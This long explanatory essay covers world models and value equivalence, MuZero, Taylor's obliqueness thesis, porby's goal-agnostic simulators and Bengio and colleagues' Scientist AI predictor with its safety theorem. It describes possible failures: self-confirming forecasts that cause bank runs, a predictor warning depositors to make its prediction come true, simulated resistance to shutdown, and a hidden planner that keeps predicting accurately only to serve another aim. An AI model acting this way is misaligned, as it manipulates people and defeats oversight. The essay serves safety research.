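With 100 states and 4 actions, a transition model has 39,600 free numbers. If the policies cover all four actions, 50 independent functions leave at most 20,000 of these undetermined, and 100 functions leave only the true model. A function that is a weighted sum of the others adds no constraint. This fits Richens and colleagues' theorem that an agent needs an accurate model to serve a wide enough range of goals. An agent with one goal can manage with much less.

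When a model is too small to get everything right, the most accurate version may not be the most useful. The standard way to fit a model, maximum likelihood, picks the version that makes the observed transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues prove that this can miss a model that would have served the goal perfectly. In an example that follows the construction in their proof, a model has one adjustable number for each junction, the probability that a car stays there. It must split the remaining probability equally between two neighbours, A and B. Suppose cars actually stay 60% of the time, go to A 30% of the time and go to B 10% of the time. Maximum likelihood sets the probability of staying to 60%, which gives A and B 20% each. If the goal depends only on reaching A, 40% is a better setting, because it gives A its correct 30% and the errors about staying and about B don't affect the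 goal.

Grimm and colleagues compared the two ways of fitting a model in a grid of four rooms, a simple catching game and a pole-balancing task. They collected data by acting at random, fitted a model, planned with it and tested the resulting policy in the real environment. Value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the models were small.

### What MuZero's model learns

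DeepMind's MuZero plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level by searching through a learned model. It converts the current state into an internal code, then predicts how each action would change that code. Training compares its predicted rewards, values and policies with targets from real play and from its own search. The internal code does not have to match the next observation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as misspecified in a way that suits the task, since training keeps it correct about value even where it is wrong about observations. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up by Grimm and colleagues, connects a simplified version of MuZero's training objective to value equivalence.

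In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether the trained model is value equivalent. They trained 30 agents each on pole balancing and a moon-landing game, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

Predictions a step or two ahead were almost exact. Errors grew with the number of steps, even for the policy that had collected the training data. They were also larger for action sequences that this policy was unlikely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later. Searching a model for longer won't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

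He and colleagues also had the agents plan without the learned policy that normally suggests which actions to search. This worked to some extent for pole balancing, though much less well than planning with the true model, and failed completely in the other two tasks. The search did much better with the learned policy, which directed it toward familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. MuZero's planner and model therefore depend on each other, and an engineer couldn't simply attach a different planner to the model.

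Jinke He and colleagues varied the policy but never the goal. A new goal usually calls for unfamiliar actions, though, so their results suggest that MuZero's model would be a poor basis for retargeting. The results don't show that value equivalence is the only cause, because a model trained to predict observations would also be less reliable about actions missing from its data. The researchers leave a comparison of the two kinds of model to future work, and they warn against generalising from MuZero to systems with other training objectives.

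### Choosing what to find out

An agent also has to decide which facts to look up and which calculations to do. If $U$ is the agent's utility, the expected value of an observation $o$ before it acts is

$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, o]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

Suppose a motorway to the airport takes 20 minutes when clear and 50 when jammed, with equal probability, and an old road always takes 30. Without a traffic report, a driver should take the old road. With one, she takes the motorway when it's clear and averages 25 minutes, so the report saves her 5 minutes. The same report doesn't help someone driving to the harbour by another route. The two drivers could start with the same beliefs about traffic, but after an hour of sensible investigation they will know different things.

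The same applies to thinking. In a 2025 online discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a commenter described choosing between an ambitious and a modest version of a programming project. The ambitious version justifies redesigning the basic data structures right away, while the modest one calls for patching the prototype. The programmer has to decide which problem to think about before knowing which version to build, and that early thinking affects which version they choose. Another commenter suggested that adopting a concept such as "atom" is partly an investment of this kind, because building and maintaining a way of describing the world takes work.

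An agent's goal can determine which questions it asks without biasing the answers. The driver asks about the motorway because she has a plane to catch, but her wish to catch it doesn't change the probability of a jam. However, her knowledge will have gaps where her goal gave her no reason to look, and a new goal may depend on those areas.

### Predicting one's own choices

The discussion with Yudkowsky began with a technique for getting out of bed, in which he pictures himself getting up and lets the picture become an instruction to his muscles. Readers asked if the technique came from active inference, a theory in which the brain acts by predicting its own actions and then making the predictions come true. Yudkowsky rejected the theory. He said human brains do reuse some predictive machinery to control movement, but called this bad design. He said prediction and planning "remain incredibly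 distinct as structures of cognitive work".

A commenter agreed that the goal can be kept separate from the model in an agent with three hypotheses and a handful of possible actions, but not in someone writing a blog post. The writer can't compare every possible post, so they make smaller decisions, such as whether to include a certain idea and whether to write for a reader like Alice or one like Bob. To judge whether to write for Alice, the writer has to predict whether the post will include the idea. But including the idea is also the writer's decision, and it depends on who the post is for.

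Some made-up scores show what follows.

| | Include the idea | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Write for Alice | 10 | 2 |
| Write for Bob | 3 | 6 |

If the writer thinks she will include the idea with probability $p$, writing for Alice is worth $2 + 8p$ and writing for Bob is worth $6 - 3p$, so Alice is the better choice when $p$ is above about 0.36. A writer who expects to include the idea writes for Alice and then includes it, while one who expects to leave it out writes for Bob and then leaves it out. Both predictions are accurate, but the first leads to a post worth 10 and the second to a post worth 6. The writer can't choose between them by accuracy, so she needs to use her goal.

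She could avoid the problem here by scoring all four combinations. But with 40 such choices there are about a trillion combinations, so she has to go back to estimating some choices while making others. The commenter thought intelligent systems other than humans might also come to plan this way. Another participant replied that the problem may be unavoidable, because an agent's choices become harder to predict as the agent becomes more intelligent.

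A reader's comment on AI researcher Richard Ngo's essay *On Goal-Models* (2026) describes a similar weakness in decision transformers, which learn to predict recorded behaviour. To make one act, a user specifies a result, such as winning, and the system produces the action it predicts for a game with that result. This action depends on an implicit prediction of how later moves will be chosen. Suppose a shortcut works only if the driver gets the next three turns right, and most recorded drivers missed one. The system will tend to avoid the shortcut even if it could make the turns. According to the comment, correcting this fully amounts to searching the tree of possible futures, which can take a lot of computation.

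Self-prediction mixes goals into only the part of the model that predicts the agent's own choices. The writer's forecast of her own post depends on her goal, but her forecast of tomorrow's weather doesn't have to. A designer could therefore store the agent's expected choices in its plan, marked as provisional, and keep them out of its model of the outside world.

### Goals stated in the model's concepts

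An agent's goal can refer only to things its model represents. Ngo proposes in *On Goal-Models* that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He calls a utility function "global but shallow" because it can score almost any state but usually considers only simple features, whereas he calls a goal-model "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of a cathedral and how its parts fit together, and may keep moving the design closer to it, without being able to score every possible cathedral. Ngo calls the proposal inchoate and says he doesn't know exactly what a world model is.

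If a goal uses the model's concepts, learning can make it out of date. Suppose a route finder's map shows the airport as a single junction, and a new map shows three terminals. The old goal still makes sense if there is a function $f$ that translates each place on the new map into a place on the old one:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = U_{\text{old}}(f(s))$$

Here $f$ sends all three terminals to "airport", so the car will drive to whichever is nearest. That terminal may be the wrong one for the passenger's flight, but the old goal didn't distinguish between them. Suppose instead that a traveller with a flat map wants to reach the edge of the world, and then gets a globe. No place on the globe corresponds to the edge, so no $f$ preserves the goal.

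AI researchers call this an ontological crisis. Another reader of Ngo's essay thought goal-models would help with it, because their internal structure records how the parts of a goal relate and why they matter. For example, if the traveller wanted to reach the edge for the view, a cliff might satisfy the goal.

The methods for supplying a goal as an input have this problem too. A forward-backward agent receives its goal as a vector $z$, and training determines what each $z$ means. Retraining the network from scratch may change which goal a vector stands for. A user can then compute a new vector from the original reward function, but has lost the goal if they kept only $z$. Storing the goal in a form that doesn't depend on the network's concepts makes it easier to replace and to preserve.

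### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2024 that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. She calls this the obliqueness thesis. She rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same goals. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values converge.

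One of her arguments is that beliefs and values can trade places. Suppose an agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises $\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$, where $w$ is the state of the world. Take any event $e$, and let $[e(w)]$ be 1 if it happens in $w$ and 0 otherwise. Define a second agent by

$$P'(w) = \frac{P(w)\,(1 + [e(w)])}{Z}, \qquad U'(a,w) = \frac{U(a,w)}{1 + [e(w)]}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The product $P'U'$ is the product $PU$ divided by a constant, so the two agents always make the same choice. For example, one driver thinks a jam has a probability of 1/2. Another thinks it has a probability of 2/3 but minds each minute half as much when there is a jam. They will choose the same roads.

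This extends Armstrong and Mindermann's point about planners and rewards to beliefs. Like theirs, it concerns only what an observer can infer from choices. If the drivers also make forecasts, comparing those forecasts with traffic records will show whose estimate is better. Training on prediction error uses this kind of evidence, so it can determine the probability without determining how much anyone minds a delay. Taylor considers this argument weaker than another of hers, that an agent's values become more consistent as it becomes more intelligent.

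Taylor also draws on logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and their probabilities can settle at almost any level, much as values can differ between equally intelligent agents. But these probabilities also change, as beliefs do, when the algorithm reasons further and makes them consistent with one another. Taylor sees no natural way to separate the part that behaves like values from the part that behaves like beliefs.

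Taylor also argues from ontological change. In the history of physics, old concepts have rarely translated cleanly into new theories, so restating a goal in the new terms distorts it somewhat. An agent could choose the translation that distorts the goal least, but Taylor points out that any measure of distortion would itself express a preference. A critic replied that a general method for translating goals may exist, and that researchers' failure to find one so far is weak evidence against it.

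Taylor says that neither side's arguments are mathematically rigorous. Hers are most persuasive about an agent that reflects on its own values and revises them. They are less persuasive about a system whose developers write the goal and decide how to restate it, though those developers would face the same choices.

### The case for keeping prediction and planning apart

Some people who disagree with Yudkowsky about much else support his position. One participant in another forum discussion argued that statistics and machine learning have produced steadily more accurate models of the world without any tendency toward planning, and expected this to continue. If so, designers choose the mixing described above for efficiency, and prediction does not require it.

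A stronger claim, made in 2026, is that mixing the two damages both. The author relies mainly on informal observation of people and distinguishes two ways of thinking about the future. In one, a person simulates what might happen without favouring any outcome, and makes only the choice that is due now. In the other, the person refuses to imagine futures that lack something they are attached to. The easiest way to avoid a painful possibility is to treat it as improbable, which makes the forecast worse. The person is then unprepared if it happens, so the plan is worse too.

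This is a good argument against letting a wish change a probability, but it is less convincing against using a goal to choose which futures to simulate, which the author also criticises. MuZero searches mostly promising moves, and it plays better than it would if it divided its time evenly among all moves. Focusing the search this way becomes dangerous when the agent treats a future it never examined as one it has ruled out. The author's own method also relies on asking "what would I do?" at later points in the simulation, so it keeps the kind of self-prediction that the blog-post example depends on.

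### Costs and matters of principle

Models are fitted to particular goals because capacity and data are limited. With enough of both, a model can be value-equivalent to the true model for every goal. *Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay by a researcher who writes as Beren, notes that engineers can freely swap the world model, planner or reward function in a fully divided system. According to a forum summary of the essay, developers still favour undivided systems because these do much of the computation in advance, during training. No model of the real world is complete, so some errors always remain, but designers can choose which to accept by considering a wide range of possible goals instead of committing to one.

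Limited agents also let their goals guide inquiry mostly to save resources. A limited agent needs some rule for deciding what to investigate, and in that sense it needs a goal, but that goal doesn't have to be the one it will later pursue. Reward-free exploration uses targets that favour no particular later reward, though it requires much more experience.

When an agent's choice depends on its own forecast of that choice, more than one forecast can be accurate, and extra computing power doesn't change that. Choosing between them requires a criterion other than accuracy. This applies only to the agent's own future choices and whatever depends on them.

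The need to restate goals is also a matter of principle, and it may become more pressing as systems become more capable, because a system that learns more will revise its concepts more often. Developers can still keep the goal in a separate place, but they can't write it once and leave it there, because each major change in the model's concepts may require someone, or the system itself, to decide what the goal now means.

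## Training a predictor without rewarding the effects of its predictions

Developers wouldn't have to write, store or restate a goal for a system that only predicts. People could ask it what would follow from each possible action and then choose for themselves, or write code that chooses. Pretraining already gives language models something like this role, because it scores them only on how well they predict text. However, a predictor could still turn into something that pursues outcomes, either because the people who write text want things or because people react to the predictions they read.

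### Text predictors as simulators

*Simulators* (Janus, 2022) compares GPT, OpenAI's family of text predictors, to the laws of physics. Those laws apply equally to a kind person, a murderer and a rock, and GPT can likewise continue a story about any of the three. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. A simulacrum can pursue a goal with great skill, but a new prompt will make the same model simulate that character's worst enemy. GPT is a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning that it has learned to predict rather than to do something else that happened to score well.

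The pseudonymous writer porby turns this idea into a definition in *FAQ*, an online dialogue. A system is "goal agnostic" if it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, and if a random sample of its behaviour is very unlikely to come from a dangerous agent that resists correction. To show why the definition needs both parts, porby imagines a machine with a two-position switch. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it tries to bring about the worst possible outcome. It has no preference that holds in both positions, but half its settings are disastrous. A language model is more like a switch with a vast number of positions, very few of which produce such an agent.

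porby also explains why training should keep preferences conditional. Suppose a model learns to predict both chess and antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If the antichess player's preferences leak into an ordinary game, the model predicts the wrong move, and training weakens the leak. As developers add more games, writers, programs and scientific records, fewer preferences remain that all of them share. The argument therefore depends on broad data. porby accepts that a model trained to predict one particular human in all conditions would not be goal agnostic.

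Similar reasoning applies to a model that wants to predict well. Suppose a text continues as a poem 70% of the time and as an easily guessed list of even numbers 30% of the time. A model that wanted easy predictions later might exaggerate the chance of a list. But in pretraining the rest of the text already exists, so raising the forecast for the list from 30% to 60% can't change what comes next, and only raises the expected loss on that step from 0.61 to 0.79. If training instead rewarded the model for correctly predicting text it had written itself, steering toward lists would increase its reward.

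These arguments rule out preferences that make predictions worse, but other preferences can survive. Nearly all people want to stay alive, so a model that predicts what a person would say will probably predict resistance to being killed. Rocks and data logs have no such preference, so it is conditional on the model predicting a person, as porby requires. But an AI assistant is always in a conversation, so the condition holds almost every time anyone uses the model.

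In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby distinguishes a model's own goals from goals that appear in its output. A model's own goals would show up as systematic bias in its predictions, so an ideal predictor, which has no bias, has no goals of its own. Real models can easily fall short. For example, after OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4, the probabilities it gave on a standard test matched its actual success rate less closely, though porby doesn't take this as proof of goal-seeking. The ideal also excludes, by assumption, cases where the model could make either of two predictions and have it come true.

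### Keeping claims apart from facts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a predictor that explains what people say and do without imitating them. Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into formal requirements and proves a safety theorem about it.

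Language models learn from text that doesn't reliably show whether a sentence is a measurement or a sales pitch. Scientist AI's training data would mark the difference. A record counts as a factual observation only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Any other record is treated as something somebody said, with its source, venue and time. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The record is evidence that the company said so, and the predictor has to infer separately whether the product is safe.

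Suppose 70% of such products are safe, and companies call them safe 99% of the time when they are and 90% of the time when they aren't. A model that predicts press releases should expect the word "safe" about 96% of the time. But when a company calls a product safe, the probability that it is safe is only about 72%. A language model may be able to calculate both numbers, but it is trained only to predict what the company will say.

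Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to work out the 72%, so they require training to consider that someone may have made a claim because it is true. A trained component called the Explainer proposes this and other unobserved statements, and the predictor assigns them probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to dominate these explanations, because one fact, such as a drug's effect, can account for many separate reports. Experiments need to test this assumption, which is weakest on subjects where the data consist almost entirely of opinions. A model trained on such data might learn to treat "x is true" as meaning "respectable people say x", which would fit much of the same data.

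The method treats threats and plans the same way. A statement such as "I won't let them switch me off" becomes evidence about its speaker, and the predictor is never trained to continue in that speaker's voice. For preferences that most writers share, this is a more direct response than porby's appeal to variety. Because the predictor learns only from data marked this way, the design doesn't start from a pretrained language model.

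### A training target that ignores results

The predictor $Q$ gives a probability $Q(y \mid x)$ for a statement $y$ given some context $x$. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the starting beliefs and the evidence:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $D_n$ is a fixed set of $n$ records and $P_0$ is the prior, the starting beliefs, which favour causal models with short descriptions. Training minimises an error $J(Q)$ that is zero only if $Q$ matches $P_n$ on every question. Bengio and colleagues call the target $P_n$ honest because the prior and the data fix it completely, so it cannot depend on any preference about an answer's effects. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

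There must also be no part of training that rewards, ranks or selects a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers, although the predictor may still learn to forecast those effects.

An example shows what this excludes. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, but if an influential system publishes a forecast of at least 50%, depositors withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95%. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome.

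| Published forecast of failure | True probability after publication | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.20 |

Forecasts of 10% and 95% are both self-confirming, but 95% scores better because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a one-in-ten risk. Suppose developers let two versions of the system, one forecasting 10% and the other 95%, publish forecasts for 100 such banks each, and keep the version with the smaller total loss. They will keep the one that forecasts 95%, because its loss is about 20 and the other's is about 33, even though 95 of its banks fail instead of 10. The developers meant to reward accuracy, but they rewarded causing failures because they measured accuracy after the forecasts were published.

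The effect depends on how training uses the results. Ordinary gradient descent treats each recorded outcome as given, so it moves a forecast of 30% toward 10% and a forecast of 60% toward 95%. It doesn't tend to jump from the low forecast to the high one, though the starting forecast still determines whether the bank is likely to fail. Reinforcement learning, or choosing between finished versions of the predictor, rewards a forecast for the outcome it helps produce and so favours 95%. Scientist AI avoids all of this within a training run because its dataset is fixed in advance and never includes the results of the run's own forecasts.

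### Choosing between self-confirming forecasts

Training on a fixed dataset still leaves two self-confirming forecasts for the bank. Scientist AI handles this by treating publication as an action whose effects the predictor can estimate. A forecast $q$ is consistent if

$$q = Q\bigl(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q)\bigr)$$

where "do" means that someone sets the published value, as opposed to merely observing it. The scaffold around the predictor chooses between consistent forecasts by a written rule, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. The choice still affects whether the bank fails, but people can read the rule and change it.

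For some questions, any published forecast will be wrong. Suppose a motorway has an 80% chance of a jam, but publishing a forecast of 50% or more sends enough drivers elsewhere to cut the chance to 20%. The scaffold can publish 50%, which has the smallest error, or withhold the forecast. The 2025 proposal suggests making predictions as if the system didn't exist or couldn't affect the world. This gives a harmless 10% for the bank, but it gives 80% for the motorway, and publishing that forecast would cut the chance to 20%.

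porby doubts that language models often have this kind of freedom, because even a short prompt contains many clues about which prediction fits. That may be true of stories, but in the bank example the same evidence supports both forecasts.

The pressure toward alarming forecasts can also return through choices made outside the training run. Bengio and colleagues allow a later dataset to include the results of earlier forecasts as ordinary records, which is reasonable because those records show the effects of publishing a forecast. But if a company keeps whichever design made the most accurate forecasts last year, or customers choose the forecaster with the best record, they select for self-confirming forecasts just as training could.

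In theories such as active inference, organisms minimise prediction error, partly by acting. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* matches this error with the loss used to train a simulator. A predictor can also reduce its error by acting, once its outputs influence the data later used to score it.

### Consequence shuffling

Bengio and colleagues also look for a mathematical property that would express indifference to outcomes. They propose relabeling futures that are indistinguishable under the prior and checking that nothing else changes.

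Let $\Omega$ be the set of possible worlds. A consequence shuffle $\sigma$ is an invertible map from $\Omega$ to itself that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probability of every event. For example, it might swap heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle,

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

$\sigma Q$ denotes the predictor that answers each question as $Q$ answers the shuffled version. The training objective is consequence-invariant if $J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$. The training process is consequence-invariant if a step from $\sigma Q_{t-1}$ to $\sigma Q_t$ has the same probability as a step from $Q_{t-1}$ to $Q_t$.

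The posterior passes this test because it depends only on the prior, which shuffles preserve, and the dataset, which they don't change. A real predictor makes asymmetric errors and would almost certainly fail, especially early in training. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the objective and the training process to be invariant, but they don't require this of every predictor produced during training.

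In one of their examples, a counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of a step up equals the published forecast of that chance, limited to between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is self-confirming, so all of them are equally accurate. A predictor could steer the counter toward +5 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below +5 and 25% whenever it is above.

If a shuffle swaps up and down, an invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at −3 must forecast 25% at +3. Steering toward +5 requires forecasting 75% at both, so invariance rules out this kind of steering. It doesn't rule out steering toward 0, which requires 75% at −3 and 25% at +3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection is only as strong as the symmetries that the predictor's questions can express.

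It is also unclear how well this symmetry captures the rule against rewarding results. Bengio and colleagues argue that it detects an objective that favours one of two equally probable futures. For example, an objective that rewarded the failure of one bank but not of an equally sound rival would change if a shuffle swapped the two. But rewarding accuracy after publication treats both banks alike, so the swap doesn't detect this reward, even though the reward favours panics at both. The written rule clearly excludes it. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the rule and the symmetry to future work.

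### The safety theorem

A perfectly trained predictor would match the posterior, but real training stops before reaching that point. Bengio and colleagues try to bound the chance that the resulting predictor is dangerous.

The designers first specify a harmful event $H$, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor itself estimates would raise the log-odds of $H$ too much if released. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $H$ is the bank's failure, publishing a prediction of 95% raises its log-odds from −2.2 to 2.9, while publishing 10% leaves them unchanged. A predictor is dangerous if, according to the honest posterior, deploying it behind this guardrail still raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit.

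The theorem divides all possible predictors into narrow bands with similar values of $J$. At any point $t$ in training,

$$\Pr(\text{predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialisation. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper bound on the factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band at initialisation, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million.

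The proof applies the two limits to each band and adds the results, but it doesn't show that either number is small. If there were only one band and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were the exact factor by which training increased the dangerous share, the right-hand side would be the dangerous share after training. So the safety case depends on the reasons for expecting each number to be small, and on some further assumptions.

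One assumption is that the honest posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail, but checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 100 answers each raise the log-odds of $H$ by 0.09, just under a limit of 0.1 per answer. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 9, which turns a risk of one in 100,000 into about 7%. Bengio and colleagues say that a real deployment would have to check the whole sequence or give it a total risk budget.

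The prior and the data must also be neutral. If someone chose the records so that sound inferences from them led to harm, a predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still do damage. Training must also give enough weight to questions about harm, or the average loss could be small despite large errors on those questions.

The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training receives no signal about which predictors would cause harm after deployment. It can favour dangerous predictors only by accident, if danger correlates with something training does select for, such as coherence or fit to the data. Consequence-invariance supports this argument by ruling out direct selection for outcomes, but it doesn't rule out such accidental correlations, so the theorem has to assume a limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$.

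A simpler guarantee doesn't need $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe. The theorem adds protection for the predictors that training produces before then.

### How rare dangerous predictors are

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that this is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

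An appendix replaces independence with geometry. Within a band $B$, it bounds the chance of a dangerous predictor by

$$\exp\left[K_B(t) + K_B^{\mu} + \log N_H(B) - d_B \Psi_B\right]$$

The last term measures how rare a harmful error pattern is among all possible error patterns, where $d_B$ is the number of dimensions in which predictors in the band can vary. $N_H(B)$ is the number of harmful patterns. $K_B^{\mu}$ measures how much random initialisation favours dangerous predictors, and $K_B(t)$ measures how strongly any information available to training, such as gradients, points toward them.

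The last term can be very large in high dimensions. Suppose a predictor's errors form a random direction in 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 matter for a particular harm. On average, 1% of the squared error lies in those 100 dimensions, and the chance that 5% or more lies there is below $10^{-89}$.

The weakness of this argument is that a network's errors can share a cause. Suppose one accurate predictor in a million has a flaw that makes it underestimate harm whenever a certain kind of plan is under way. That flaw could cause all 10,000 errors, so at least one accurate predictor in a million would be dangerous, however many errors the plan required. Networks generalise by using the same machinery for similar questions, so we should expect their errors to be correlated. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and describe it geometrically, saying that the last term can collapse if harmful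 errors lie in directions that a large share of the band's predictors occupy.

One proposed test of the claim is to search for dangerous predictors at similar levels of loss. Finding many would refute the claim, though it could still be false if the search found none. Accurate predictors are especially hard to sample because random initialisation almost never produces one. Researchers would need indirect methods, such as those physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy.

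### Predicting an agent and containing one

To predict a grandmaster's next move, a system has to find good moves, so an accurate predictor of people who plan may contain a planner. porby describes a possible failure in which a predictor comes to use one general planner for most of its predictions, giving the planner a new target each time. As training continues, the planner becomes capable enough to recognise that it is in training. Its target then switches to something else, and it keeps predicting accurately only as a means to that end.

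porby doubts that training would converge on such a planner, that its target could switch too quickly for training to correct, and that a planner with an extra aim could predict as well as one without it. The first stage by itself needn't be dangerous. A planner that takes its target from each question resembles a goal-conditioned policy, which has abilities without a fixed goal. The danger comes from the switch, and porby is right that gradient descent has no obvious reason to make it if the extra aim costs accuracy. But an aim that affects behaviour only after deployment costs little in training, so the argument is weaker there.

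Bengio and colleagues answer that the posterior can include a hypothesis about a malicious agent without itself becoming a malicious agent. If the evidence supported that hypothesis, an honest predictor would raise its estimates of harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. To avoid this, a hidden planner in the network would have to make those estimates too low. People could find the planner's reasoning if it appeared among the Explainer's statements. Otherwise, the low estimates would conflict with the stated reasons, and training would penalise the conflict.

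This reply doesn't cover knowledge that the network can't put into words. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly addressed the problem of getting a model to report everything it knows, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. For knowledge that stays hidden, they rely on dangerous predictors being rare, so a shared cause of error would weaken this defence too.

### Predictions that need investigation

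Another objection is that a system can't answer hard questions just by thinking about a fixed dataset. It has to choose what to look up and which experiments to run, and such choices usually depend on a goal, as the previous section explained. In an appendix on capability without goal-directedness, Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold or people can make these choices while the predictor stays passive.

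The predictor may use a tool only if this reduces its approximation error on the current question. The system marks any new documents as claims or facts, then adds the result as extra context. If a trained component chooses the tools, developers must define its success as an improvement in $J$.

$J$ measures the predictor's distance from the posterior, so the predictor can't improve its score by making the world more predictable. If success instead meant being right about whether a bank will fail, the predictor could warn the bank's largest depositors, helping to cause the failure, and then confidently predict it.

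The same rule excludes most experiments, because an experiment supplies new evidence rather than showing what the existing evidence implies. According to the 2025 proposal, probabilistic predictions can guide experimental design without reinforcement learning. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of one half, and scientists can run a test that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 60% of the time. Ordinary code can calculate that the tests would yield 0.53 and 0.03 bits of information on average and recommend the better one, so no trained component needs the goal of finding the answer.

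Code can rank a list of experiments this way, but a person or another system has to propose the experiments first. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of agents with tools to later work. They also warn that training the predictor on the results of its own interactions would bring back the selection pressure they are trying to remove.

### The state of the proposal

The 2026 paper reports no trained predictor and no experiments. It specifies what the process that separates claims from facts must achieve, but gives no algorithm for it. It argues that the relabelled data lose no information, but doesn't show that existing training methods could reach the accuracy of ordinary language models on the new objective. Lu and Bengio, writing later in 2026, also describe Scientist AI through its design requirements and report no tests.

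Lu and Bengio write that the design removes the predictor's incentives to manipulate people or acquire influence. The technical paper supports the narrower claim that training doesn't directly reward such behaviour. It doesn't rule out the behaviour arising by accident, and nobody can yet calculate $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$.

Bengio and colleagues limit their claims in other ways too. The theorem defines danger by the posterior rather than the true state of the world, so a predictor that ignores a hazard counts as safe if the data contain no hint of it. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, questions designed to fool the predictor, or several predictors interacting. Designers must also specify the harmful event, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult problem.

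They suggest several tests for any system developers build. Researchers could ask both whether a claim is true and whether people say it, and check that the answers differ where they should. They could also check that paraphrasing or translating a question doesn't change the answer. As an early experiment, they could fine-tune a pretrained language model on Scientist AI's objective and compare its safety and accuracy with those of other systems. Such a model would already have learned to imitate people, so the experiment couldn't show whether training from scratch avoids this.

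## How much capability requires training on outcomes

The Scientist AI design involves no training on the effects of the system's outputs. Developers could adopt designs like it while losing little capability if reward mainly brings out abilities that pretraining has already produced. If reward creates abilities that no other method produces, systems trained without it will be less capable, and competition will favour systems trained with it.

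*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest claim for reward. It proposes that knowledge, perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities all serve the maximisation of reward, so an agent that learned to maximise reward by trial and error could acquire most or all of them. Silver and his co-author Richard Sutton returned to the theme in a 2025 paper on what they call the era of experience. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarises the idea as AI moving beyond learning only from human data, toward learning from its own interactions and observations.

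*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) objects to relying on a single number as the reward. Abel and Ho's toll gates show that some goals can't be expressed that way, but this doesn't establish whether reward can produce ability. In games it clearly can, since DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go from reward alone, without studying human games. Language models are harder to judge because they learn a great deal from text before they receive any reward.

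### Reward for correct answers

The usual way to train a language model on outcomes is to give it problems that a program can mark. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each problem and scores each answer against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

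Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time gets at least one correct answer in about 15% of groups of eight attempts. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, a group will almost never include a correct answer. Reward can therefore strengthen only solutions that the model already sometimes produces. The model might still reach new solutions in stages, if practice on easier problems makes correct answers to harder ones more common.

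### Counting the problems a model can solve

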